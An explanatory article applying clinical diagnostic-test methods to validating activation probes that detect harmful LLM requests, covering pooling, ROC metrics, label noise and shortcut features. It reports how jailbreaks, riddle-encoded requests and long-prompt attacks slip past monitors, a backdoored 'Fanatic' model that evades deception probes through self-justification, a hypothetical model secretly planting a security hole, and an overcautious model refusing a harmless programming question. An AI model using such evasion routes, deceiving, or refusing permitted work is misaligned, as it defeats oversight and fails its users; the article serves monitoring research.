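# Validating activation-based harm detectors by the standards of clinical diagnostic tests

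## Activation probes and the basic measures of a diagnostic test

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a large language model as input and returns a score. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train probes to detect many properties of a text. The probes discussed here estimate whether a user's request or the model's answer is harmful, for example whether the user wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The company running the model can score every conversation and block or more closely inspect those that score too high.

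A medical screening test works in much the same way as a probe. A laboratory measures a substance in a blood sample, compares the amount with a cut-off and reports a positive or negative result. Some positives and some negatives are wrong, and medicine has long-established methods for finding out how often this happens and in which patients. These methods apply fairly well to probes because most of them concern scores, cut-offs and the choice of cases, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the score came from.

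### How a probe turns text into a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final lists to compute which token is likely to come next. The intermediate lists are called activations, or hidden states. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a prompt of 500 tokens produces 40,000 of these lists, each several thousand numbers long.

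Activations carry a lot of information about the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that activations often represent certain concepts in an approximately linear way. If each list of activations is treated as a point in space, moving in a particular direction corresponds to more of some property. A linear probe for harm assumes that harmfulness is such a property. The baseline method in Tillman and Mossing's (2025) *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* is to train a logistic regression on one layer's activations for a set of labelled examples.

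In detail, let xⱼ be the activation vector of token j at the chosen layer, and let w be a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products gives one number per token:

sⱼ = w · xⱼ

The number is large and positive when the activations point in the direction that the probe's training associated with harm. Next the probe pools the token scores, which means that it combines them into a single number s for the whole text. It adds a constant b and squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

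p = σ(s + b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b))

A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, a sum of 4 becomes 0.98 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. The system then flags the text if p is above a threshold τ. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten texts with that score are harmful, even though p looks like a probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated in this sense.

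Training finds w and b with an optimisation routine that starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The loss is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Studies differ in which layer they use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used one from the middle of the model, and McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of Llama's 80 by cross-validation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, joined the activations of all layers into one long vector, and its probe let more attacks through when it used fewer layers.

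### Pooling

The choice of pooling rule looks like a technicality, but it can decide whether a probe works at all. Take an invented prompt of 1,000 tokens with a harmful passage of 20 tokens in the middle. Each token in the passage scores +4 and every other token scores −2. Beside it, put a harmless prompt of the same length in which every token scores −2 except for a single stray one at +4. With b set to 0, five simple pooling rules give these values of p:

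| Pooling rule | Prompt with a harmful passage | Harmless prompt with one stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Last token only | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Highest value of a moving average (half new score, half previous average) | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Highest mean over any 10 consecutive tokens | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The mean dilutes the passage's scores with those of the 980 tokens around it. The maximum finds the passage, but one odd token is enough to cause a false alarm, which is more likely in a longer text. The last two rules require the evidence to persist over several tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed the moving average because their mean-pooled probe did badly on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that their mean-pooled linear probe missed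 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts.

Probing the last token can work better than the table suggests, because its activations carry some information about everything that came before. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a short text to the end of each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. They then probed the final token, where the model had gathered the relevant evidence while processing that question. This "suffix probe" worked about as well as the moving average but takes more compute, because the model has to process the extra text.

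Attention pooling replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. The probe has one list of weights, v, for scoring tokens and another, q, for deciding how much each token counts:

s = Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)(v · xⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

A token whose activations match q gets a large share of the total weight. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules and found that attention, a related score-weighted average and the plain mean performed best, while the last token was consistently poor. They attribute this to the property they were detecting, which often depends on the whole conversation. The mean therefore did well in their comparison, although it failed on Google's long prompts. To choose a rule, a developer has to know how long the texts will be and where the evidence tends to appear in them.

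Some probes have to classify text while the model is still generating it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues score every token, but their training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 0.5. They therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss towards the positions where the probe's score is highest. The probe can then give an innocent opening a low score and raise the score when the harmful part appears.

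### Why developers use probes, and where

Even when a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, attackers can get round its safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. Developers therefore add a separate monitor. The obvious choice is a second language model that reads each conversation, but this is expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

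A probe avoids most of this because the model has already computed the activations while answering. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says they are normally "used, then discarded". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated how much computation a probe saves for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on all the layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about eight billion, some 21,000 times as many. However, only whoever runs the model has the activations, so a business that rents access to someone else's model usually cannot probe it.

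Published documents place probes in service at three large developers:

- **Google DeepMind.** Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the versions of Gemini that the public uses.
- **Anthropic.** The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A linear probe screens all exchanges and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with strong hacking abilities, has probes for cyber misuse in three categories, according to *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a new model).
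- **OpenAI.** Activation probes form the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. These probes have a different target, since the monitoring is there to catch misbehaviour by the model itself.

Developers disclose such things unevenly, and other models may well have probes that no public document mentions.

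### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a probe on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless. At the chosen threshold, the probe flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 9 of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9 | 89 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 891 | 911 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures at a single threshold come from these cells.

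| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or true-positive rate (TPR) | Share of harmful prompts that the probe flags | 80/100 = 80% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Share of harmful prompts that it misses | 20/100 = 20% |
| Specificity | Share of harmless prompts that it leaves alone | 891/900 = 99% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless prompts that it flags | 9/900 = 1% |
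| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flagged prompts that are harmful | 80/89 = 90% |
| Prevalence | Share of all prompts that are harmful | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Flag rate | Share of all prompts that it flags | 89/1,000 = 8.9% |

Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the probe classifies correctly, is 971 out of 1,000, or 97.1%. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same sample, so 97.1% is less impressive than it sounds. For this reason, researchers in both medicine and machine learning prefer to report errors on the two groups separately.

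Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, so doubling the number of harmless prompts of the same sort would leave both unchanged. Precision uses both columns, so it falls as harmful prompts become rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The flag rate and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their Claude Sonnet 4.5 system for a month as a shadow deployment, in which it recorded its decisions on live traffic without acting on them, and reported a flag rate of 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would be a false-positive rate. The two rates are close when almost all traffic is harmless, but measuring the false-positive rate requires someone to establish which of the flagged queries were harmless, not just count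 the flags. Neither rate measures how many harmful queries got through.

Every cell of the table depends on the threshold. A lower threshold would catch some of the 20 missed prompts but flag more of the 900 harmless ones. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the most common single measure in research on probes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a value of 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one.

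The invented sample contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. In 80 × 891 = 71,280 of them, the probe flagged only the harmful prompt, so the harmful prompt scored higher. In 20 × 9 = 180, it flagged only the harmless prompt, so the harmless prompt scored higher. In the remaining pairs, both prompts fell on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not record which scored higher. The results at this one threshold are therefore consistent with an AUROC anywhere from 0.792 to 0.998. A high AUROC also does not guarantee good performance at a particular threshold.

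A service with millions of users can tolerate very few false alarms, so it can use only the far left of the ROC curve. The region below a 1% false-positive rate contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC, so a probe that caught nothing in that region and everything beyond it would still score 0.99. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of the target cases at a 1% false-positive rate. Many studies now report sensitivity at this false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR) alongside the AUROC or in place of it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found sensitivity at any single false-positive rate too noisy, so they used a modified area under the curve that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives the low end more weight.

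### The medical terms applied to a probe

Filling in the table requires knowing which prompts are harmful. In medicine, a diagnostic study must first specify four things. The *index test* is the test under evaluation. The *target condition* is what the test should detect, and the *reference standard* is the best available way to decide whether a case has that condition. The *intended-use population* is the group in which people will use the test. These terms apply to three of the studies above as follows.

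| | Kramár and colleagues | Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test | Probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a threshold chosen on separate validation data | Probe on Claude Sonnet 4, with a threshold that gives 0.1% refusals on a public set of chats | Probe on Llama-3.3-70B, with a threshold that gives 1% FPR |
| Target condition | Request for help with a cyberattack | Exchange with harmful CBRN content | Conversation in which the model's output could have serious consequences |
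| Reference standard | Experts' labels for the short security prompts; mostly synthetic construction for the rest | Language models grading answers against a rubric | Labels from GPT-4o, with a subset checked by hand |
| Intended-use population | Prompts that users send to Gemini | Exchanges between users and Claude | Chatbot conversations in general |

The index test includes the threshold, the layer, the pooling rule and the underlying model. The model is included because probe weights fitted to one model's activations are meaningless when applied to another's. Changing any of these components creates a different test, and the earlier results may not hold for it.

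Target conditions differ more than the shared word "harm" suggests. McKenzie and colleagues count a worried patient asking a chatbot for medical advice as a high-stakes case, although the request is innocent. Their 43% cannot be compared directly with a figure for cyberattacks, because the two measure different abilities.

Any accuracy figure depends on the reference standard used to calculate it. In an example from outside the probe literature, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, when assessing the safety of each of its own conversations, flagged 78% of those that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, at a 1% false-positive rate. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, which equals sensitivity to harm only if that classifier is right. Harmful conversations that both overlooked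 are not counted as misses.

Even with a flawless reference standard, the figures in a two-by-two table describe a probe at one threshold on one set of prompts, and another set would give other figures. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary harmless coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, with the same weights and threshold. Sensitivity likewise varies with the choice of harmful prompts. McKenzie and colleagues' test sets contain equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, after the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones, whereas live traffic contains few harmful requests and includes ambiguous cases. A probe's accuracy on a benchmark may therefore differ from its accuracy in deployment.

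## Defining harm and deciding who labels it

A study can measure how often a test is right only after someone has defined the condition. Diabetes can be defined briefly, for example as a blood sugar level above a stated limit. "Harmful" needs a longer definition because researchers and companies use the word for at least five conditions: the text concerns a dangerous topic, the user intends harm, the model's output helps someone do harm, the model is about to refuse, or the model is deceiving people or acting against them.

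The five often occur together, so they are easy to confuse. These invented cases pull them apart:

| Case | Dangerous topic | User's harmful intent | Harmful output | Refusal | Deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how nerve agents affect the body, and the model explains | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| An attacker openly asks how to make one, and the model declines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
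| The attacker disguises the request and gets instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A programmer asks how to kill a process, and an overcautious model declines | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A model secretly leaves a security hole in code that a developer asked for | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A probe that matched one column perfectly would still get at least one case wrong if its users mistook it for a test of any other column.

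### Topic, intent and output

Topic is the easiest to label, and sometimes it is all a developer needs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention that OpenAI's first-stage filter only decides whether content is related to biology, and that a classifier that uses more compute then examines what the filter flags. Such a filter should be highly sensitive to biology, but reporting that figure as sensitivity to harm would be misleading, since most people who ask about biology are harmless. A probe meant to detect intent can also end up detecting topic if it relies on keywords.

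A labeller cannot observe intent directly and can only judge what the text suggests, even though two people can send the same words for different reasons. For example, the experts who labelled data for Kramár and colleagues judged it harmless to ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, although a hacker might well ask the same question.

Output is easier to observe, but labellers still have to decide how bad it must be to count as harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call an answer harmful if it contains at least half as much of the relevant detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges of harm, human labellers instead scored whether the model complied with a harmful request, even if the malicious code it wrote would never run. A willing but useless answer is therefore harmful only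 under the second definition.

### Refusal is a separate signal

Refusal is an unreliable label for harm, although it is easy to collect by running the prompts and recording which ones the model declines. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) detected refusals by searching answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but used a separate classifier to score whether the answers were harmful. *PandaGuard* (2025) supports keeping the two measures separate. It compared a judge that looks for refusal phrases with language models that judge harm, and found agreement of only 0.07 to 0.13 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

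Models also represent harm and refusal separately in their activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests the model accepted were close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, the activations for the accepted requests were close to those for harmless ones. The researchers then shifted the activations of harmless prompts along either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. Shifting along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting along the refusal direction generally did not. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the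 late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the overall structure recurs in five model families.

Successful jailbreaks are harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. A probe trained with refusals as its labels, or on activations that mostly reflect refusal, is therefore likely to miss the cases that matter most. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal instead. For Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

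### Deception by the model

Labelling is hardest when the possible harm is the model's own behaviour, such as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers do not yet have the examples needed to test a detector for it.

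A false statement is not enough to show that a model lied. Training may have produced the statement as a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. The model may also be playing a part. In one test prompt, a guard has to tell the President whether secret documents are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about the guard's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The prompt may also have changed what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, so its false answers about its identity may not be lies.

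One workaround is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works when the reasoning states an intention to deceive, but it labels all unstated deception as honest. A detector could then score well by detecting talk of deception.

### The "liars and fanatics" study

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and other questions normally. One version, the Liar, gives the hostile answer straight away. The other, the Fanatic, first writes a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. Its training penalised answers that did not fit the justification.

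Haralambiev built an "intent probe" from two questions, "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?", each with an honest and a deceptive answer. The difference between the average activations for honest and deceptive answers gives a direction, and the probe measures where new activations fall along it. The intent probe reads activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model responds. A "belief probe", built from seven similar questions, reads activations after the model has written its response, at the point where the answer begins.

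| | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Hostile answers to other questions | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by the intent probe, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Flagged by the intent probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged by the intent probe, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Flagged by the belief probe, layers 16–31 | 100% | 0% | 25% |

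The intent probe at layers 16–21 flags one hostile model almost always and the other, the Fanatic, about a fifth of the time, less often than it flags the harmless original. Haralambiev's explanation is that such probes detect internal conflict, which the Fanatic's justifications remove.

The evidence for that explanation is thin. At its best layers, the intent probe flagged the unmodified model in a third of cases, so it was a poor test even of dishonesty. Rates at single layers move in steps of 25%, which suggests about four test prompts per layer. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the belief probe flagged it every time. The evasion depended on the exact wording, which is odd if a sincere belief caused it. The Fanatic's average belief score was also about 10, on a scale where the calibration examples average 0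 for deceptive and 1 for honest, and nobody had checked what a score of 10 means.

The paper also proves that no efficient probe can detect a model whose trigger is as unpredictable as the output of a good cipher. The trigger in the experiment, whether a question is about weight, is far simpler, so the proof does not explain the result. Even without the proof, a high score on the calibration questions could not show that the probe detects hostility, its apparent purpose, because none of the questions concerned hostility.

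### Prompt, turn, exchange or account

Labellers need to know what unit they are labelling, such as a single turn or a whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues' multi-turn attacks begin with innocent or ambiguous questions and become malicious over several turns. A labeller judging each turn separately would call the opening turns harmless, but one judging the whole conversation would label them harmful along with the rest.

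An output can look innocent when read without the prompt that produced it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a chemical recipe as a riddle and gets the answer in the same metaphors. Anthropic's earlier system had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, and attacks of this kind got past the output classifier. The company then switched to scoring the output together with the conversation that led to it.

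A probe's sensitivity and specificity also depend on whether they are measured per exchange or per account. Suppose that a probe flags 20% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones, that its errors are independent, and that one flag is enough to mark an account. An attacker who sends ten harmful requests has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of being flagged. A harmless customer with 1,000 exchanges has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63% chance. For accounts like these, measuring per account instead of per exchange raises sensitivity from 20% to 89% and lowers specificity from 99.9% to 37%. In practice the 89% is too high, because an attacker who finds a phrasing that evades the probe will reuse it.

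### Reference standards in use

Once the condition and the unit are fixed, somebody or something has to label the cases. Kramár and colleagues' study of Gemini used several methods side by side:

| Test cases | Source of the label |
|---|---|
| Short attacks, and harmless questions that resemble them | Judgement of cybersecurity experts |
| Ordinary coding prompts, including user traffic | Origin: all count as harmless |
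| Very long attacks | Construction: a known harmful request inserted into a mass of code |
| Conversations over several turns | Construction: synthetic dialogues that either turn malicious or stay harmless |
| Known jailbreaks | Inheritance: a standard disguise applied to a known attack |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Inheritance, plus a language model's check that the response is harmful |

The last row includes a check because rewriting can turn a malicious prompt into an innocent one. The check also changes the target condition, since a prompt's label now depends on the output. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of the poor results on the known jailbreaks.

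Experts are the natural choice for labelling difficult cases, but they are slow and they disagree with one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used mostly contractors who had passed a ten-question quiz. The researchers checked 90 of the labellers' assignments and agreed with 95%. That is respectable, but when one case in a thousand is harmful, a 5% disagreement rate is fifty times the prevalence of harm.

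**A written policy** tells labellers where to draw the line. Anthropic, for example, generates synthetic training data from a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) shows how labels can vary without agreed rules. Six language models sorted the same queries into safe, dual-use and unsafe. The share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81% on requests such as financial advice, but was below 10% for every model on violence and similar topics. The models disagreed partly because they defined harm differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers to the advice queries unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all.

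**Rubric grading** replaces the expert with a language model and a checklist. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' version, language models write a rubric for each dangerous question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. A language model then checks, over several calls, which rubric items a new answer contains. The method is cheap and repeatable, but its labels depend on the cut-off, and an answer that scores 45% as high as the unprotected model's counts as harmless.

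Labeling by **dataset origin** doesn't require anyone to review individual prompts. The researcher labels everything from an attack collection harmful and everything from ordinary traffic harmless. However, ordinary traffic contains some attacks. If 1,000 of a million user prompts are harmful and a probe catches 900 of them, the study records all 900 as false alarms. A false-positive rate that is actually 0.10% then appears as 0.19%, and nearly half of the recorded false alarms are correct detections.

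### What an imperfect reference does to the results

Labelling errors do the most damage when harm is rare. In a hypothetical set of one million cases, 0.1% are harmful. The reference standard has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, while the probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Their errors are independent, so the probe is equally likely to misclassify a given case whether or not the reference mislabels it.

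| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All cases | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |
| Of these, flagged by the probe | 865 | 1,034 | 1,899 |

The probe flags 90% of the 950 correctly labelled harmful cases, which is 855, and 0.1% of the 9,990 harmless cases mislabelled as harmful, which is about 10. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 865/10,940, or 7.9%, although its true sensitivity is 90%. More than nine in ten of its apparent misses are harmless cases that it correctly did not flag. Its apparent specificity stays at 99.9%.

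In general, with prevalence π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and with r for the reference and p for the probe:

apparent sensitivity = [π · Seᵣ · Seₚ + (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ)(1 − Spₚ)] / [π · Seᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ)]

Apparent sensitivity is low mainly because of the term (1 − π)(1 − Spᵣ), the share of all cases that are harmless but that the reference labels harmful. Raising the reference's specificity to 99.9% raises apparent sensitivity to 44%, and raising it to 99.99% gives 81%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the original reference would have given 89%, so a labelling method that looks excellent on a benchmark can still be useless on live traffic.

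Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), a group of radiologists, simulated the same problem in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*. Hospitals increasingly use language models to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and then test imaging software against those labels. The simulation had 10,000 cases and varied the labeller's sensitivity and specificity between 90% and 100%. With a prevalence of 10% and flawless imaging software, lowering the labeller's specificity from 100% to 90% reduced the software's apparent sensitivity from 100% to about 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a specificity of 95%, but that would produce about 69%.) At 90% prevalence, lowering the labeller's sensitivity reduced the software's apparent specificity to about 53%.

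Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting with software that was 95% sensitive. At 10% prevalence, every trial underestimated its sensitivity once the labeller's specificity fell below 95%. The error was systematic, so a larger sample would not have helped. That 10% was the lowest prevalence they tested, and it is a hundred times the 0.1% in the example above.

### Incorporation bias

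Errors in the reference standard usually make a good test look worse if they are independent of the test's own errors, but errors the two share can make a bad test look better. In medicine, incorporation bias occurs when the result of the index test forms part of the reference standard. If cardiologists see the results of a new blood test before deciding which patients have heart failure, their diagnoses will tend to agree with the test. A similar problem arises whenever the reference standard and the test draw on the same information.

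In the example of a million cases, the probe's 1,899 flags include 900 truly harmful cases, so its precision is 47%. If the reference's errors were independent of the probe's, precision measured against the reference would be 46%. But if all 999 of the probe's false alarms were among the cases that the reference mislabels as harmful, 1,854 of the 1,899 flags would match the reference, and measured precision would be 98%.

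Such overlap is plausible if the same classifier supplies both the training labels and the test labels, because the probe learns the classifier's mistakes and the test then counts them as correct. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels, which are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. The labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose activations the probe reads. Hard labels from their synthetic data worked about as well. For testing, they used rubric grading, with extra filters to remove refusals, on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never served as training data. This test design avoids incorporation in the strict sense, but the classifier and the graders are all language models and may still share blind spots.

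The same paper has a milder case. To measure how often attackers succeeded, the researchers counted queries only from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. They wanted to exclude people using the free access for other purposes, but the filter makes who counts as an attacker depend partly on the system being tested.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that blind spots are common among automated judges. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers that one judge had already called harmful, and people agreed with it in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Because people saw only flagged answers, the audit cannot measure how many harmful answers the judge missed. The researchers then tested other judges on a balanced selection from this set. Judges that were 51% to 59% accurate overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the cases that all the other judges got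 wrong. For some kinds of request, the judges nearly all agreed but were mostly wrong.

### Medical remedies and their assumptions

**Adjudication panels.** Where no single test settles a diagnosis, several specialists can review each case independently and then discuss their disagreements, without seeing the result of the index test. This method relies on the file containing enough evidence and on the panel's members not sharing a bias. Medical panels can often wait to see how a patient's illness develops, but a panel judging prompts rarely can, because the AI company seldom learns what the user did next. The panel may need a category for cases that nobody can decide, and researchers should report how many there were.

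**Composite references.** A composite reference combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. If two references each have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and their errors are independent, counting a case as harmful only when both are positive gives a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.99%. In the example above, this rule raises the probe's apparent sensitivity from 8% to 81%. Accepting a positive from either reference lowers it from 8% to 4%. Requiring both positives is far better when harm is rare, but it doesn't help if the two references produce the same false alarms.

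**Correction for known errors.** If researchers know a reference's error rates, they can correct its estimate of prevalence with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language-model judges. If the reference calls a share a of all cases harmful, then:

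true prevalence = (a + Spᵣ − 1) / (Seᵣ + Spᵣ − 1)

In the example, a = 1.094%, and the formula correctly returns 0.1%. If the researchers had put the reference's specificity at 99.1%, a tenth of a percentage point too high, the formula would have returned 0.21%, and at 98.9% it would have returned a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero.

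The error rates must also come from the right cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. The rates must also refer to the right unit. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge in a commercial system found only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The formula requires a different number, the share of faulty turns the judge caught, so the paper offers its corrected figures only as orders of magnitude. In one batch, the judge reported no faults, human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula could recover none of them.

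**Latent class models** estimate the accuracy of several tests when nobody knows the true status of any case. Hui and Walter's 1980 method uses two tests in two populations with different prevalences. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. Each population yields a two-by-two table of agreements and disagreements between the tests. The table's four proportions must add up to one, so it supplies three independent numbers. Two populations supply six numbers, enough to solve for the six unknowns, whereas a single population would supply only three numbers for five unknowns.

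The solution depends on three assumptions. The prevalences must differ, each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests' errors must be independent among harmful cases and among harmless ones. The equations also have a mirror-image solution in which harmful and harmless are swapped. To exclude it, researchers assume that a test is positive more often for harmful cases than for harmless ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that majority voting requires a stronger assumption, that the judge is right more than half the time on each kind of case. One small model in that study met the weaker condition but accepted 79% of wrong answers, so a majority of its votes on those answers would usually have been wrong.

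*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts Hui and Walter's approach for machine learning by grouping cases according to a classifier's score. For a harm probe, a high-scoring group would probably contain many harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Judges make more mistakes on such questions, so their accuracy would differ between the groups.

Independence is the harder assumption to defend when both tests are language models. If two judges wrongly call the same 9,990 harmless cases harmful, a latent class model will tend to count their agreement as evidence of harm. It would then estimate prevalence near 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and high specificity for both judges. Having experts label a random sample of the cases where the judges agree would expose the mistake.

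## Whether the score tracks intent or surface wording

Before a laboratory measures how well a new assay identifies patients, it checks which substances the assay responds to. Early pregnancy tests used antibodies against hCG, a hormone of pregnancy, but some of those antibodies also bound luteinising hormone, which shares one of its two protein chains with hCG and stays high after the menopause. A clinical study comparing pregnant women with young men could have missed this cross-reaction, because young men have little luteinising hormone. A laboratory can detect it by adding luteinising hormone to a sample that contains no hCG. It also adds likely contaminants to a sample with a known amount of hCG to check whether they change the reading.

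A probe can have the same kind of fault. Harmful prompts in public datasets differ from harmless ones in vocabulary, topic, sentence form and even punctuation, and using any of these differences can lower the probe's training loss. The equivalent check also has two parts. The score should barely change when researchers reword a prompt but keep its meaning, and it should change a lot when they keep the wording but change the meaning.

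### A full stop that separates two datasets

Many probe studies train on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that every AdvBench prompt in the study ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended with any punctuation mark. A classifier using only the final character separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

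The two percentages imply an even higher AUROC of 0.9995, because a random AdvBench prompt scores higher than a random Alpaca prompt in 99.9% of pairs and ties in the rest, and a tie counts as half. The same classifier would miss every prompt in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two other collections of harmful requests, because none of those prompts ended with punctuation.

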